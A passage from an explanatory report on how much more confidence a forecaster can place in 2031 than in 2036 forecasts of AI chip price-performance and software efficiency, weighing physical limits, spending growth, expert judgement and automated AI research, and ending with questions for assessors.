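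The worked example does not count gains from lower precision, but they matter a great deal in a forecast that does. If speed doubles each time the number of bits halves, moving from 16 bits to 4 gives a fourfold gain, equal to five years of progress at the worked example's pace. Some chips already offer 4-bit arithmetic, and the number of bits can halve only twice more before reaching one.

The saving from moving data less is also limited. Hadshar quotes Cotra's estimate that communication made up 70–80% of the cost of a GPU. Even if moving data became free, the remaining 20–30% would cap the total saving at 3.3- to 5-fold. Cotra's factor of 3 would account for most of that.

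To see how a one-off gain affects the two dates, suppose the underlying doubling time is 3.5 years and a single threefold gain arrives before the end of 2031.

| | By 2031 | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying trend | 2.7× | 7.2× |
| With the one-off gain | 8.1× | 22× |
| Forecaster's floor | 4× | 16× |
| Margin above the floor | 2.0 | 1.4 |

In the forecast, growth averages 52% a year until 2031 and 22% a year afterwards. The forecaster has good reason to be more confident about 2031 than 2036, since the margin shrinks while the range of possible outcomes widens. Extending the first five years' pace to 2036 would give a 65-fold gain, three times the forecast.

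This reasoning tends to produce forecasts that are too low, because engineers find gains that nobody had listed. Moore thought in 1975 that clever design could add little more, yet growth continued for decades at a slower pace. The long trend in computing may consist largely of one-off gains that came one after another. Besides the gains she could foresee, Cotra allowed for unknown improvements to silicon chips and for new kinds of hardware, such as optical computing. A forecaster who counts only known gains will underestimate efficiency more for 2036 than for 2031.

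### Limits on transistors, memory and power

Forecasters disagree by decades about when physical limits will matter. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu expected current types of graphics chip to stop improving between about 2027 and 2035. In Cotra's model, computation per dollar levels off only at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 18 doublings above her revised figure for 2025. At one doubling every 2.5 years, that would take 45 years. Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things, since a chip can get cheaper after it stops getting faster. If Hobbhahn and Besiroglu are right, the limit could arrive before 2031, the worked example's first date, or between 2031 and 2036, its second. Physical limits are therefore a weaker reason than they first seem for having more confidence in the 2031 forecast than in the 2036 one.

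A limit can also stop progress on one measure but not another. According to Hadshar, one team in the 2022 tournament argued that peak speeds might stop rising while memory kept improving. Chips would then spend less time waiting for data and do more useful work at the same peak speed. The worked example counts only peak speed, so its forecast could be wrong even if buyers were getting more from each dollar. Another team thought the limit might come from how far engineers can split a computation into parts that run at the same time.

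Electricity is a clearer case of a constraint that tightens with time. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI projects that AI's demand for electricity will grow about 1.6-fold a year and reach 1.2% of the world's total by 2030. Five more years at that rate would multiply AI's demand by more than ten, to around 13% of the world's 2030 total. Power companies might meet the 2030 demand with little change to their plans, but meeting the 2035 demand would require an enormous building programme. A power shortage would not directly change how much computation a chip's purchase price buys, but it would push chipmakers to improve energy efficiency instead and could leave them with fewer buyers.

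Epoch AI looked for reasons growth might stop before 2030 and found no single compelling one. This supports confidence in the five-year forecast, although 2031 falls just outside the period studied. For the years after 2030, forecasters can point to limits to show that some growth rates cannot last, but they can rarely show which year those rates will end.

### Growth in staff and spending

Progress in chips and software depends on how much money and research goes into them, and both have grown far too fast to keep up that pace for another decade. Nvidia announced data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the third quarter of its 2027 financial year, 110% more than a year earlier, so spending had clearly not slowed by then. But at that rate, its annual data-centre revenue would reach about $18 trillion after five years, so its growth has to slow before 2031.

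Training runs face a similar problem. Epoch AI estimates that the computers for the largest training run of 2030 will cost about $200 billion if training computation keeps growing about fourfold a year. If price-performance improves 49% a year, spending must grow 2.7-fold a year to sustain that growth. At that rate, the computers for one run in 2035 would cost about $28 trillion, roughly what the US economy produces in a year.

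The number of chips also limits how fast training runs can grow. When Epoch AI wrote *AI in 2030*, a single leading training run occupied about 2.5% of the installed capacity in leading AI chips. Training computation was growing 4- to 5-fold a year and installed capacity 2.3-fold. At those rates, one run would occupy every chip in about five to seven years, between 2030 and 2032. Companies also need chips to serve their users, so growth in the largest runs must slow before then, and software gains that depend on scale would slow too.

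The same kind of calculation applies to research effort. In the updated version of Davidson's model, research inputs must grow 140% a year for software efficiency to triple annually. Suppose they grow at that rate until the end of 2031 and then at 30% a year. Efficiency would rise 243-fold in the first five years but only about 5-fold in the next five. A forecast that efficiency would keep tripling every year would be right for 2031 but 47 times too high for 2036.

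This is a stronger reason than the others for lower confidence in forecasts for 2036, because the arithmetic rules out current growth rates for a whole decade. It is much less useful for predicting when the slowdown will start. According to Hadshar, several teams in the 2022 tournament argued that spending was already levelling off, because training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years and Meta and Google were cutting costs. The boom began soon afterwards. Budgets and hiring plans give reliable information for only a year or two, and a slowdown that must happen by 2036 could easily start in 2028.

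### An expert's word that a forecast is solid

Some forecasters state how much they trust their forecast without giving a mechanism. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, Cotra described her forecast of hardware prices as most "solid and plausible out to ~2040 or so" and "substantially more murky" after that. Such a judgement can draw on knowledge that is hard to put into a formula. But Cotra's is no reason to trust a forecast for 2031 more than one for 2036, since both years fall before 2040. She also did not attach a probability to "solid", so nobody can check whether that description was justified.

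The date also makes these estimates look more stable than she thought they were, since she called them "unusually unstable" in the same report. Her later revision changed the forecast's starting point, so it affected the supposedly more certain years as much as the less certain ones.

More recently, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project wrote in their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expected dates had barely changed and that better models and evidence made them "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, new evidence led the group to move its dates much earlier. The August update was reasonable given what they knew, but an expert's confidence reflects the evidence available at the time, and a surprise can overturn it at any horizon.

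### AI that speeds up AI research

Every reason so far makes slower progress more likely after 2031, but automated AI research could make progress faster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains how, using a simple model in which AI systems do all the research into AI software and the number of chips stays fixed.

Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. What happens next depends on how much harder the second doubling is:

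- If it takes six papers, two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows down.
- If it takes three papers, two researchers need one and a half months, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Progress speeds up, and in the model it becomes infinitely fast after eight months.

Forethought sums this up in a number, *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

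Estimates of *r* from past data are about 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4) and between 0.8 and 3.5 for chess programs, logic solvers and other software. Forethought raises its estimate to between 1 and 4 to allow for improvements that those data leave out, such as new abilities. These adjustments, each up to a factor of 2, are judgements rather than measurements.

Progress could still be fast while it is slowing. If efficiency is doubling every month when full automation arrives and *r* is 0.7, the first five doublings, a gain of roughly 30-fold, take about ten months. The one-month doubling time is a guess, but starting at four months would still give an 8-fold gain in about 16 months.

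The main objection is that research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. All the data used to estimate *r* come from years when researchers had more computation each year, so some of the progress attributed to researchers in the model may have come from faster chips. Each increase in scale may also have let researchers find easy improvements that they could not have found with a fixed number of chips. Forethought accepts part of this objection and lowers its range for *r* to between 0.5 and 2. The value that separates slowing from accelerating progress, 1, is well inside that range.

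Forethought also gives reasons to think that research could get around the shortage. More efficient software reduces the computation each experiment needs. AI researchers could design experiments better, remove bugs before running them and stop them as soon as the answer is clear. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training computation. The argument from small experiments is weaker for new methods than for familiar ones. In the MIT experiments, the advantage of Transformers grew with scale, so a laboratory limited to small tests could overlook or underrate such a method.

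Training time could also slow progress, since each new generation of models can take months to train. Forethought answers that developers could use part of any efficiency gain to shorten training runs. With a 30-fold gain, for instance, they could cut training time to a third and still have a 10-fold gain left for a more capable model.

Lifland and colleagues argue that the acceleration has begun. They rely mainly on estimates by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these they calculate that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under their most aggressive August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. If algorithmic efficiency would otherwise triple each year, a lasting speed-up of that size would raise the five-year gain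 from 243-fold to about 11,000-fold.

Lifland and colleagues now think that AI that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Most of their simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. But METR's estimate is uncertain, since METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusions.

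Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also take self-improving AI seriously in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), and they expect capabilities to keep rising quickly. But they doubt that most tests of progress towards self-improving AI measure the right thing, because most use tasks where success is easy to verify. The researchers see a growing gap between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

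Research into efficiency includes both easily verified and open-ended tasks. A computer can check whether new code runs faster, but someone has to decide which ideas deserve a large experiment. If open-ended work takes up 40% of research time and AI cannot help with it, research can never run more than 2.5 times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. A speed-up of 1.7 times is well below that limit, so METR's estimate and the rejected papers are compatible. The disagreement is about what happens once AI has taken over the easily verified work. Kapoor and colleagues are best known for arguing that human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society. That argument is about how fast people adopt AI, and it gives little reason to expect slower gains in efficiency.

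For software, automated research makes the five-year forecast less certain too, because the change it brings may come in 2027. A forecaster who cites automated research as a reason to doubt the 2036 forecast but not the 2031 one is probably expecting that change too late. The case for more confidence in 2031 than in 2036 is stronger for hardware. Even if AI designed far better chips in 2028, companies would still need time to build factories and manufacture them, so most of the benefit would come after 2031. In the meantime, more capable AI could increase demand for chips and push up their prices, which would lower price-performance.

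### Putting a change of trend into numbers

The simplest method is to replace the single growth rate with several possible ones. Suppose price-performance is equally likely to grow by 15%, 32% or 52% a year for the whole decade. The gains are 2, 4 or 8 times after five years and 4, 16 or 66 times after ten. The range widens, but the 32% and 52% rates meet the floor at both dates, so the forecaster should be equally confident in both. Uncertainty about a constant rate therefore cannot explain a fall in confidence from 80% to 60%.

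If the trend has some chance of breaking each year, confidence should be lower at ten years than at five. For a forecaster who is sure of meeting the floor unless progress stalls, an 80% chance for 2031 implies a risk of about 4.4% a year. The same risk over ten years leaves a 64% chance, close to the forecaster's 60%. Reaching exactly 60% requires the risk to rise to about 5.6% a year after 2031. This risk may be why many people feel less sure about a later date. However, it explains the fall only if the trend is far enough above the floor that ordinary variation cannot cause a miss, and a trend with a 2.5-year doubling time is not. The risk is hard to estimate because breaks are rare. One break in 40 years of records would be consistent with anything from about 0.1% to 12% a year.

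Weighted scenarios take more work but show the forecaster's reasons. According to Epoch AI, the most credible causes of a departure from the trend are changes in investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and automated research. The first two would usually slow progress, and automated research would speed it up.

The case below applies scenarios to the 2036 line of the worked example. It assumes the 54% annual growth that would justify the forecaster's 80% for 2031, so the middle estimate for that year is 8.7 times. The table shows three paths after 2031, with yearly shocks that follow the rule linking volatility to the pace of progress. The two sets of weights are illustrative.

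| After 2031 | Doubling time | Middle gain by 2036 | Chance of at least 16× | Weights, version A | Weights, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits nearly stop progress | 10 years | 12× | 39% | 25% | 50% |
| The older pace returns | 2.5 years | 35× | 77% | 50% | 40% |
| AI speeds up chip progress | 1 year | 277× | 96% | 25% | 10% |
| **Overall chance of at least 16×** | | | | **72%** | **60%** |

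In version A the overall chance is 0.25 × 39% + 0.5 × 77% + 0.25 × 96%, or 72%. To justify the stated 60%, the forecaster has to believe something like version B, in which progress has about an even chance of nearly stopping after 2031. Someone who expects only a return to the older pace should give the 2036 line more than 60%.

The result depends heavily on the first five years. If price-performance doubles only every 2.5 years until 2031, version A gives 50% and version B gives 32%. An assessor should therefore check the pace the forecaster assumes up to 2031 before arguing about later years.

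### Questions for the forecaster

If the forecaster's confidence drops between the two dates, the assessor should ask:

- Which products or plans make the nearer date safer, and in what year do they end? Plans that end in 2028 leave three years of the five-year forecast uncovered.
- Are those products ahead of the trend at the prices buyers will pay, or only at the speeds that the manufacturer has announced?
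- Have chipmakers already used the expected one-off gains, and do those gains count under the forecast's definition?
- In which year does the slowdown start, and what stops it from starting before the nearer date?
- How likely is faster progress after the nearer date? A forecaster who lists only possible obstacles will usually set the later probability too low.
- What yearly risk of a break, or what weights on scenarios, would reproduce both stated probabilities? If the answer is even odds of a near-halt, does the forecaster believe that?

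If the forecaster's confidence stays the same or rises, the assessor should ask:

- How far is each floor below the middle estimate? A low floor at the later date can justify equal or greater confidence.
- What yearly risk of a lasting slowdown does the later probability include? If the forecaster has never considered one, the probability is too high.
- How much money, electricity and research effort does the forecast require in its final year, and who would supply them?
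- If automated research is supposed to make up for physical limits, does it improve the quantity in the forecast? Better software does not raise the number of operations a chip performs per dollar.
- Would the later probability survive if AI research turned out to need more experiments than the available chips can run?
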